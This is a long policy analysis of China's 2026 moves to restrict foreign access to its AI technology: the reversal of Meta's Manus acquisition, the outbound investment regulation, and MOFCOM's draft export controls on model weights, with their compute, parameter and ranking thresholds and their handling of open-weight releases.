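If Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude, as the US alleges, distillation has already weakened the main American form of control, which is restricting who can use a model. Anthropic can refuse a customer, and Commerce can order it to refuse a whole country. But Kimi K3 is an open model, so anyone can download it, along with whatever it learned from Claude.

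## China's move towards restricting foreign access, December 2025 to August 2026

### The sale of Manus

The Chinese government intervened in the sale of Manus, an AI company, months before it discussed limits on AI models. Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks such as market research or coding with little human help. Its founders started it in Wuhan and Beijing, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek after its launch in March 2025. That summer the founders moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore and dismantled the Chinese operations. Chinese start-ups often make such moves, commonly known as "Singapore-washing", to reach foreign investors and work under looser rules on exports and data.

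Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, in a deal that Reuters valued at about $2 billion. Manus had passed $100 million in annualised revenue by then, according to Quartz (2026). Meta would also get Manus's engineers and their methods for making several AI models work together.

In January MOFCOM said it would review Meta's acquisition of Manus. The inquiry covered foreign investment, technology exports and data leaving the country, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Meta replied in March that the deal met all legal requirements. That month the Chinese authorities barred two of the three founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition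 and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The order came from the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for risks to national security, under measures in force since January 2021. The NDRC and MOFCOM lead these reviews together. A foreign buyer must notify the office before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field such as key technologies, and the office can also review a deal that nobody reported. A review has up to three stages, which last 15, 30 and 60 working days (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). If the office prohibits a deal that the parties have already completed, it can make them sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

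Other Chinese laws would have been less useful. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the rules on technology exports and data do not let the government reverse a change of ownership. Competition law does, but the regulator would have had to produce evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons, neither of which the security review required. According to the firm, this was the first time China had used the 2021 measures to undo a completed deal.

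The measures apply to foreign investment inside China, but Manus was based in Singapore. The NDRC got around this by referring to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than of a particular company. Zhou, of the Chinese law firm JunHe, expects regulators to look at where a company developed its technology and where its staff and data come from, regardless of where its holding company is registered. The NDRC did not say which of Manus's connections to China it based its decision on, so the founders of other relocated start-ups can't tell how many they would have to cut.

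### How Meta and Manus separated

By the time of the order, Manus's employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and its investors had received their money. Meta had also built much of the agent technology into its own systems. The founders considered raising about $1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back, then turning it into a Chinese joint venture that could list in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*.

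In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). A week later three of Manus's original investors, HSG, ZhenFund and the Chinese technology company Tencent, were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026).

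Manus announced on 11 August that it would soon be independent again. It told customers that some data created since the acquisition had to be deleted to satisfy regulators in certain jurisdictions, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. It resumed independent operations under its founding team on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

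The order restored Manus's independence, but it probably came too late to keep all of the company's know-how from Meta. The two teams had worked together for months, and Meta's engineers will remember at least some of what they learned. A government can prevent that kind of loss only by intervening before the buyer and seller combine their staff and software.

### The June rules on overseas deals

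On 1 June, the State Council published its Regulation on Outbound Investment, which allows the council to intervene earlier and took effect on 1 July. Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) notes that the State Council had passed it on 17 April, ten days before the NDRC's order. The government was therefore already preparing broader powers while it reviewed the Manus sale, although news reports presented the regulation as a response to that affair.

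The 2021 measures cover foreign investment in China, while the June regulation covers investment abroad by companies and individuals in China. It defines this broadly, as using assets, equity, loans or guarantees to gain ownership or control of a foreign business. Freshfields, an international law firm, concludes that founders who put Chinese technology into a new Singapore company are already making an outbound investment. The government could review that step without waiting for a buyer like Meta.

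Article 15 provides for security reviews of outbound investments that "affect or may affect" national security, and of later sales of the assets involved. If an investor defies a decision, the authorities can order it to sell its shares and ban it from investing abroad for one to three years. Reuters' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) calls this China's first comprehensive legal basis for undoing completed overseas transactions. The regulation does not specify which deals the government would consider a threat, and as of June the ministries had not issued detailed rules on thresholds or deadlines.

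Article 13 bars investors from getting around export controls by transferring know-how through technical staff sent abroad, guidance given from China or cross-border training. Freshfields compares this with the American deemed-export rule, but that rule applies to foreigners who acquire knowledge inside the United States, while Article 13 applies to people who pass it abroad.

In the Chinese text printed in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, Article 13 prohibits staff transfers as a way of moving goods, technology, services or data whose export China already prohibits or restricts. This is narrower than Reuters' description of the article as a ban on moving talent abroad in sensitive sectors without approval. China listed recommendation algorithms in its export catalogue in 2020, but in June 2026 the catalogue had no entry for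 frontier models. Article 13 therefore covered an expert in recommendation algorithms more clearly than an expert in training large language models.

The fines are modest. An investor who refuses to abandon a prohibited investment pays 0.5 to 1 percent of its value, or $10 million to $20 million on a deal the size of Manus. (The newsletter's English translation renders the Chinese per-mille sign as a percent sign, so its figures are ten times too high.) A forced sale would cost far more, and serious cases can lead to criminal prosecution.

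The regulation does not restrict open-weight releases as such. Publishing weights does not give a developer a share in a foreign business, so there is no investment to review.

### Reported limits on travel and funding

Less is known about how the government controls AI staff's travel. On 26 May Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced, strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. Reuters relayed the report but could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). According to a Ground News summary, *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, officials consider a person's strategic importance to the country, not seniority or employer. Alibaba and DeepSeek declined to comment.

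Such a system would go further than Article 13, because an engineer could need permission for a holiday or a conference even if no controlled technology was involved. It might keep some training methods inside China, but it would also make it harder for Chinese researchers to present their work and meet foreign colleagues, and might encourage some to leave before they become important enough to need approval.

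The government had also barred large technology companies, including ByteDance and Moonshot, from taking American capital without approval, according to Bloomberg's May report on Manus. A foreign investor may gain influence over a company or see its plans without buying it outright.

### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

On 7 July Reuters reported that officials had spent the past month discussing limits on overseas access to the models themselves. MOFCOM led the meetings and the NDRC attended. The companies present included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model had come close to the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. The report, which The Straits Times ran as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, relies on three people not authorised to speak to the media. Neither the agencies nor the three companies responded to Reuters.

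Beijing had taken several real steps in the months before the report, so the report's contents are easy to confuse with rules already in force.

| Measure | Who decided or described it | Status at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the Manus sale | NDRC | Ordered on 27 April; separation nearly complete |
| Security review of outbound investment | State Council | In force from 1 July |
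| Approval for some AI staff to travel | Bloomberg's sources | Reported, not officially confirmed |
| Limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, closed and open | Two of Reuters' sources | Discussed, not adopted |
| Leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence | One of Reuters' sources | Discussed |
| New limits on who may fund AI start-ups | One of Reuters' sources | Raised as a possibility |
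| Different rules for different levels of open-source AI | Legal experts at a May roundtable | Proposed outside the talks |

Two of the sources said officials were still discussing the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models. That would be the practical choice, because China cannot recall weights already downloaded abroad. Reuters could not find out how the limits would work or whether they would take effect.

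According to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, participants in the May roundtable proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers would have to either withhold the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict their use to China. Restricting use to China would work better for a model offered through an API than for an open-weight one, since a single user in China could pass the weights to someone abroad.

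OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), a later summary, suggests that the government was considering controls on chip technology and important training data as well as models. The summary is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, so it is weak evidence by itself, but MOFCOM's October proposal did cover these areas.

### Why Beijing might restrict its own models

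Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos.

This fear is probably a reason to limit Chinese models because Chinese developers will soon build ones with abilities similar to those of Mythos. Limits wouldn't stop an American agency that already has Mythos, but if Chinese developers publish their weights at once, anyone else who wants to attack Chinese networks can use them. A delay would let Chinese companies find and repair flaws first, as the members of Project Glasswing did with Mythos.

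Beijing also wanted to protect know-how, which is an older motive. MOFCOM began its inquiry into Manus in January, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos. ChinaTalk points to a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security", so Chinese officials may see little difference between protecting know-how and protecting national security. This motive explains the Manus order, the travel limits and the proposed penalties for theft fairly well. It explains limits on open weights less well, because open weights give away only part of a developer's method.

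The American example may have influenced the timing. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Trivium China, argues that Beijing had watched Washington work with developers to control the release of models like Mythos and wanted "a similar function". The talks began around June, the month when the US issued both its order on voluntary reviews and its export order to Anthropic. That timing fits Trivium's view, though Chinese officials could have had the same idea because of their own worries about Mythos.

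### Kimi K3 and Xi Jinping's speech

Despite the talks, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, nine days after the Reuters report. The open-weight model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). The Wire China (2026), a magazine on Chinese business, reported that it was the first Chinese model to do so.

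It is unclear whether Moonshot posted the weights that day or later. The date matters because a government can intervene after a company launches a model on its own servers but before it releases the weights. Few people could run K3 at home, because the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and a user needs a large group of AI chips to hold them. Cloud companies, large businesses and governments have the equipment.

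MOFCOM, which was leading the talks about limits, also publicly defended Moonshot. After the United States accused the company of distilling American models to build K3, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had done so and added that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* identifies this as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation.

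The day after K3's launch, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text (Xi, 2026, *Full text*), he called on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also promised practical help to poorer countries, including 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years.

In the same speech, Xi said that AI must remain secure and under human control, and compared it to a powerful horse that needs a rider. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports that he wanted laws, risk assessments, early-warning mechanisms and emergency-response systems to support that control.

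These two parts of the speech are compatible, because a government can encourage open source in general and still hold back a few models it considers dangerous, as the legal experts had proposed in May. Xi did not promise that Chinese companies would publish their strongest models.

Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). This is harder to reconcile with the July talks. Chinese diplomats have used similar language against American chip controls. If Beijing cut foreigners off from Chinese models on national security grounds, Washington could quote Xi's words back. Beijing would presumably answer that its limits were narrow and necessary, as American officials say of theirs.

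### What limits would cost China

Semafor reported that limits could raise costs for the many American businesses that depend on cheap Chinese AI. They could also undermine Beijing's argument that its open models, unlike expensive and restricted American ones, help lower-income countries develop. American companies were already trying to compete on price, and Mark Zuckerberg had promised "aggressive" pricing for Meta's first premium AI.

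China would be giving up this advantage at a good time to use it, because the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos had just made American models look less dependable. Under new Chinese limits, a foreign company could keep the weights it had already downloaded but could no longer count on getting the next version, so it might choose another supplier before its current model became outdated.

China might lose fewer users than the download figures suggest, because most downloads are of small models, which a rule aimed at models like K3 would not affect. The damage to its prestige would be greater, because people notice a country's AI when its best model tops a leaderboard.

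Supporters of limits can reply that openness suits a country that is catching up. ChinaTalk describes Chinese companies as "fast followers" that gave up revenue by publishing their weights and designs but gained trust, users and recognition. A follower reveals little that the leader doesn't already know. Once it catches up, rivals can study its designs and build on its models, and its weights may give attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere. The Wire China suggests that a strategy that has so far suited both the industry and the government may now need limits.

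K3's success makes this argument stronger than it was a year earlier, but first place on one coding leaderboard does not put China at the frontier in general. The chip shortage also gives Chinese companies a reason to publish weights that is unrelated to catching up. If Beijing made a company keep its best model closed, the company would have to serve foreign customers with its own scarce chips or lose them. American developers mostly sell access already, so they would lose much less from a similar rule.

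A delay would hurt China less than a ban. If a company held back its strongest model for a few months, Chinese software makers could use it to repair their systems, and most foreign users would probably wait. But the delay would do little to protect the model's design, which rivals could study as soon as the weights came out.

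## China's draft export controls on AI, October 2026 onwards

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and science ministry issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue. The proposal came three months after Reuters reported on private talks with Chinese AI companies. According to MOFCOM, 23 of the technologies concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

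Since 16 October, the announcement has also required anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies to register the export with MOFCOM beforehand. The proposed bans and licences will bind companies only when a final catalogue takes effect, and there was no sign of one by early December. Until one does, a Chinese company sending a large model abroad must register the export but does not need the new licence.

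### What the list covers

MOFCOM proposes to prohibit the export of 14 technologies and to require licences for 26. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibitions and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries. On several subjects, the draft would ban exports of the most sensitive technology and require a licence for a related one.

| Subject | Export prohibited | Export needs a licence |
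|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data", with exceptions |
| Agents | Agents for certain highly sensitive uses | Other agents above set performance levels |
| Cybersecurity | AI for network attacks; AI that writes and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software flaws |

The highly sensitive uses are in critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. For other agents, the draft sets levels for how far they can carry a task, their accuracy, their success rate, and how well they can operate a computer system. A shopping assistant that can fill in a form would probably fall below those levels. Adapting a powerful agent mainly for a defence ministry could move it from the licence list to the prohibited list.

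The AI entries also cover chip design, memory chips, fast connections between chips in large computing clusters, tools that detect AI-generated content, and some technology for China's minority languages. In ChinaTalk's view, the entries on frontier models, chips and clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on training data, cyber abilities and minority languages mainly protect state security. It places those on agents and content detectors somewhere in between.

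In public, MOFCOM talked mostly about security. Its spokesperson warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI to attack critical systems, as translated in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. That is a good reason to control software that writes malicious code, but it doesn't explain well why China would control methods that make a model cheaper to train. For those methods, the government more likely wants to protect a commercial lead.

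MOFCOM also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, but Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors called it "more than routine maintenance" in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministries have revised the catalogue many times since 2001, but ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which they required companies to register exports while the additions were still a draft.

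### Registration since 16 October

A company must register through MOFCOM's online platform in four situations:

- It transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM specifies another situation by notice.

The duty to register extends to exports that a company had begun but not finished by 16 October. A company that signed a contract in August to deliver a model's weights and then its training code may have to register before handing over the code.

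A company registering an export has to identify itself and the recipient and give the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also covers the technology's secrecy grade. Each company decides whether its technology is on the list, so cautious companies will probably register some exports unnecessarily, and others may fail to register some that they should.

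MOFCOM said it wanted to understand the demand for such exports and guard against risks before issuing the final rules. ChinaTalk similarly thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license. Both explanations are plausible because nobody outside the companies has a full record of how often they send weights to a foreign subsidiary or customer. Without that data, MOFCOM would have to guess how many licence applications a rule would produce.

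The trigger for foreign control closely matches the sale of Manus to Meta, and ChinaTalk says it effectively codifies that case. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence in future, even if the start-up has moved its headquarters abroad. For now, the start-up only has to register.

### When a large model needs a licence

The main entry on large models covers their "core technology", which includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), underlying source code, architecture, and methods for training the models better or running them faster. A developer could therefore export controlled technology without exporting a complete model, for instance by giving a foreign partner the code that keeps thousands of chips working together during training.

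The entry covers any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or has a "global leading" level of ability. A note to the draft defines "global leading" as a place in the world's top 10.

English-language reports disagreed about how these tests relate to training on important data. The Straits Times described a single test for models trained on important data that also had at least two trillion parameters or ranked in the top 10. On that reading, a company could freely export a three-trillion-parameter model trained without important data. Shivam instead listed models trained on such data separately from models that meet the technical thresholds.

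The Chinese draft supports Shivam's version. Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads the annex as treating the three technical tests as alternatives, and important data as a separate ground for control with its own exceptions. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, also writes in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that the data restrictions apply whatever a model's size. A large model can therefore need a licence because of its data, training compute, parameter count or ranking.

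MOFCOM said it had drawn on international practice, and its threshold of 10^26 operations matches earlier US federal thresholds and the one in SB 53, a California AI law. No released Chinese model had reached the threshold by 20 October. Epoch AI's estimates, cited by ChinaTalk, put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 already exceed the parameter test's two-trillion threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meituan and Xiaomi have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed two trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

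### Why a sparse model passes one test and not the other

Many Chinese developers build sparse models, a design also called mixture of experts. The model has many groups of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. This saves computing, which matters to companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips. The usual formula for training operations therefore counts only the active parameters, those that do work on a given token:

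training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would meet the parameter test as soon as its developer settled on the design. To meet the compute test, the developer would have to train it on 10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^10) tokens, or about 333 trillion. Training it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, or 9 percent of the threshold.

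The table below is illustrative. Its middle row uses the sizes indicated by the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (uses every parameter) | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 8.3 trillion |
| Sparse, the size of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 175 trillion |
| Sparse, imaginary | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 333 trillion |

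The formula is only an approximation, and it leaves out some of the work in later stages of training, such as generating practice answers. But the omitted work would have to be enormous to close a gap this wide. If MOFCOM had copied only the American threshold, the draft would have covered none of the Chinese models on the market in October.

A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, and the model would be only slightly less capable. If it was good, it might still need a licence because of its ranking.

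### The top-10 test

The ranking test is much vaguer than the other two. According to the note, the ranking can come from mainstream Chinese or foreign testing organisations or from large industrial platforms. It can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide call volume (how often users send the model requests), safety, training efficiency "or others". The draft does not name a ranking, and existing rankings often place the same models differently.

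ChinaTalk points out that a model could be covered because it ranks in the top 10 on a single narrow measure. Because call volume is one of the measures, the controls might also cover a cheap, popular model well behind the frontier. MOFCOM says that it has set precise limits so that companies know whether the controls apply to them. That may be true for most of the list, but a company could dispute whether its model is among the ten safest in the world.

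Timing is also a problem, because most public rankings evaluate a model after its release. If the developer has published the weights by then, they are in the public domain and outside the draft controls. The test could therefore miss a new open-weight model unless officials relied on private tests or the developer had first offered the model through an API. The test would work better for a model that stays closed for several months before the company wants to send its weights abroad.

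One advantage of a ranking over a fixed number is that old models drop out of the top 10 as better ones appear, without anyone having to revise the rule. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but officials would have to raise the two-trillion threshold themselves, perhaps quite soon if Alibaba carries out its plans.

### Training on core and important data

Chinese law has special categories for sensitive data, including "important data" and "core data". China's internet regulator defines important data broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Core data is more sensitive. The draft would prohibit the export of a model that was trained on core data and provides services, and would require a licence if the developer used important data.

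These entries can apply even if the original data never leaves China. Suppose a company trains a model on detailed records of the electricity grid and sends only the weights to a customer in Indonesia. China's data export rules mainly cover the records themselves, which stayed in China. Under the draft, the company would still have to check whether the model needed an export licence, because the weights carry something learned from those records.

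There are two exceptions for important data. One applies if anyone can lawfully obtain the data. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the data the developer used and does not substantially improve the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned. For this second exception, the developer must also take the necessary security measures, and the model must not reproduce the important data in its answers.

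The 0.1 percent allowance can be large in absolute terms. If officials count it in tokens, a developer with 30 trillion training tokens could include 30 billion tokens of important data, enough text for a few hundred thousand books. The draft adds the other conditions because even a small share of such a training set could contain a great deal about weapons or power stations.

Neither exception applies to the technical thresholds, so a developer with no important data would still need a licence to export the core technology of a three-trillion-parameter model.

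The data entries may matter most for small models, which make up most downloads and are far below the compute and parameter thresholds. Most general models of that size are probably trained largely on public text. A specialised model that a company trained on hospital or factory records is more likely to need a licence, and its developer may struggle to find out whether officials would consider those records important.

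### Eight routes abroad

Under MOFCOM's general test, a company is exporting a model if restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Remote use moves no weights or code, so the ministry excluded APIs, apps, websites and online software services from the controls on restricted models. The US Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of Anthropic's models in June.

The next table applies MOFCOM's answers and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis to a restricted large model. The middle column describes the draft, and the right-hand column describes the registration duty already in force.

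| Route abroad | Under the draft | Registration now? |
|---|---|---|
| API | Not an export of the model | Not a listed trigger |
| App or website | Not an export of the model | Not a listed trigger |
| The provider's own overseas servers | Export; automatic licence possible | Unclear if the provider keeps ownership and control |
| Another company's cloud abroad | Export; ordinary licence likely | Yes, if the provider licenses the model for use there |
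| First open-weight release | Export; automatic licence | Yes in practice |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls | No |
| Licensing private weights to a foreign customer | Export; ordinary licence | Yes |
| Sale of the company to a foreign buyer | Probably an export that needs a licence | Yes |

One product can involve two of these routes. To give customers in Brazil faster service, a Chinese company may put a copy of its model in a data centre there and offer it through an API. The customers' requests are not exports, but moving the weights to Brazil is an export, even if the company owns the servers and nobody else can see the file. MOFCOM considers such a deployment relatively low-risk and would allow an automatic licence.

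If the data centre used advanced American chips, the company would also have to comply with the November US rule on rented chips. A developer could get quick permission from Beijing to move its model but still have nowhere suitable to run it.

Chinese companies also sell models through foreign cloud providers. Z.ai, for example, offers its models on Amazon Web Services. The draft would not stop such an arrangement if the weights are already public. If the weights are private and restricted, the Chinese company would probably need an ordinary licence to put them on another company's machines. However, MOFCOM did not strictly limit automatic licences to a provider's own cloud, so it could grant them for some secure arrangements with other companies.

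MOFCOM also excluded what it calls lightweight deployment on local devices, such as a small model that runs on a phone. The user still receives the weights, so the exclusion doesn't fully fit the ministry's general test. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that officials have not defined lightweight deployment in detail, and that a company can't escape the rules just by calling a full-sized model a device model.

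The API exclusion mentions only restricted models. MOFCOM did not say whether foreigners could use a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data, through an API. No technology would leave China then either, but the government may care more about what such a model's answers reveal.

### Publishing weights for the first time

MOFCOM has implied that an open-weight release is an export, even though it has no foreign buyer. The ministry listed the open-sourcing of AI technology among the technology exports that would qualify for automatic licences. Technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers would be outside the controls.

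The weights of a new three-trillion-parameter model would therefore be restricted technology only until the developer published them, after which anyone could copy them without breaking Chinese export rules. The developer's unpublished checkpoints and training code would remain restricted, and releasing the finished model would not entitle the developer to send them to a foreign partner.

An automatic licence still requires the developer to report the release. MOFCOM describes this as "basically, export on report" (a rough translation). It would remove most of the wait under the ordinary two-stage procedure, but MOFCOM has not said which documents developers must submit, whether they must wait for a reply before posting the file, or on what grounds an official could refuse.

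The ministry also did not define "open source". Few Chinese releases are open source in the strict sense, so the ministry probably means to include open-weight models too.

MOFCOM would offer the same easier treatment for several other activities. A Chinese chip designer that sends a restricted design to a foreign factory to be made could get an automatic licence, as could a company that does joint research with foreign resources or helps write an international technical standard. These exceptions protect the Chinese industry's access to what it needs from abroad. A licence system that stopped Chinese chip designers from using foreign factories would have the same effect that Washington seeks from its own controls.

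The draft prohibits exporting software designed to write malicious code or any model trained on core data, so a developer could not use automatic licensing to publish either. Its treatment of general-purpose models that are also very good at breaking into computers is less clear. The draft requires a licence for AI that finds security flaws and bans AI for attacks, but a model like Anthropic's Mythos can do both. Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads the bans as depending partly on a link to critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. If officials applied the bans to any model able to attack such systems, they could block the publication of China's strongest models without using the size thresholds.

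### DeepSeek, MiniMax and the first reactions

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty, then completed open-source releases and licensed technology for use abroad.

This is useful evidence about the interim system, though it comes from a state-media commentary written to calm fears of an AI export ban. It shows that the government let two leading companies go ahead within a week, but it is weak evidence of how officials will treat the largest models. DeepSeek had no model above two trillion parameters at the time, so it may have registered because of a ranking, because it was exporting some other listed technology, or to be safe. Neither company needed one of the new licences, which did not yet exist.

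According to the same commentary, officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry associations and leading companies. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part, said the drafters kept adjusting some of the AI entries over several months as the technology changed, and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The lawyers said companies next wanted clearer guidance on how to comply.

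Commentators outside China were more worried. The Straits Times expected the proposal to add to uncertainty in an industry that already faces content controls, a licensing regime and possible US sanctions. It also thought limits on very large models could slow development as laboratories train ever larger ones. Shivam wrote that Indian businesses using DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models face similar uncertainty, because they may not know whether they can rely on future releases or deploy them commercially.

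An Indian company that gets private weights and technical support from a Chinese supplier faces more risk than one that downloads public weights, because the private weights and the support might both need an ordinary licence.

ChinaTalk pointed out that the exclusion for public technology also gives Chinese developers a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive, since they would then only have to register. The incentive is probably modest while companies expect automatic licences, but a company that doubts MOFCOM's promise to grant them has good reason to publish early.

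### An end to Chinese open weights?

Investors and foreign policy researchers were already asking whether China was ending AI exports when 玉渊谭天 published its commentary. The account replied that the draft sets boundaries and does not simply restrict exports. It pointed out that MOFCOM had written more about what the rules exclude than about what they cover.

The draft would not end the release of open-weight models by Chinese companies. It exempts every model whose weights are already public. Most small models meet none of its tests, and a new large model could go through the automatic procedure. The government does not appear to want to stop open releases, since it consulted the companies and offered them a special route for publishing rather than putting the weights of frontier models on the prohibited list.

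The catalogue had not previously required developers to ask before publishing a large language model. Under the draft, the government would learn about each major release in advance and have a legal opportunity to intervene. A ministry that grants licences automatically can later ask for more documents or take longer to reply, perhaps without changing the catalogue. The word "basically" in MOFCOM's promise already leaves some room for exceptions.

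A registration system would help the Chinese government learn of smaller developers' releases in time to intervene. It may make little practical difference for a company as prominent as Alibaba, because officials have many informal ways to influence companies and could probably have stopped a release with a phone call. The talks earlier in the year took place without any rule on frontier models.

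玉渊谭天 also contrasts the draft with American policy, saying that Washington treats countries differently according to whose side they are on, while Beijing regulates the act of exporting by objective, measurable standards. The draft's compute and parameter thresholds do apply to every destination. But MOFCOM has already said it will treat some countries differently. It has promised "more convenience and support" for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body backed by China, when they cooperate on training, technology sharing and common rules. The registration form also asks for the destination and recipient of each export, which would give officials the information they need to differentiate between countries.

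The strongest reason to expect releases to continue is that Chinese companies short of chips still need open weights to win foreign users. Refusing to permit a release would also go against the government's public promise to encourage open source. Officials are most likely to refuse anyway when a model has unusual cyber abilities, because they could say they were protecting Chinese networks.

The first test may come when Moonshot or Alibaba wants to publish another model with more than two trillion parameters after the final catalogue takes effect. If the company gets a licence within days, the boundary-setting account will look right for ordinary frontier models. If it has to wait several months, China would have something close to the pre-release review that the US set up in June, except that Chinese developers could not legally decline to take part.

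## Joint statements on open-source AI and how they fit with the controls

### APEC's AI plan and China's own proposal

Less than three months before MOFCOM published its draft controls, China hosted the meeting where Asia-Pacific ministers endorsed open-source AI. APEC's leaders had adopted an AI plan the previous autumn without mentioning open source.

APEC leaders adopted that plan, the AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. It encourages members to review their readiness for AI, train workers and officials, and attract investment in data centres and power supplies (APEC, 2025). The reviews and the exchange of policy advice are voluntary. The leaders also acknowledged members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies", a phrase that ministers reused almost word for word in 2026.

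In a speech the same day, Xi (2025) went further in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, calling for deeper cooperation on open-source technologies. He also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, through which countries would work together on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Chinese officials had suggested basing it in Shanghai. The United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI, and President Trump had flown home before the leaders met, according to the Greek news site Liberal. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *APEC Declaration Hints at a Changing Indo-Pacific* observes that APEC members did not seem to take up Xi's proposal, though they accepted the AI Initiative. China continued with the organisation outside APEC.

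### Paragraph 15 of the Chengdu Statement

APEC ministers for telecommunications and digital policy met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026 and included open source in their statement on AI. Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, chaired the meeting and called the statement APEC's first on AI to secure cooperation on open source at ministerial level, according to The News' *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

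Both governments had reason to choose their words carefully. The US had lifted its order on Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier, and Reuters had just reported that China was discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models.

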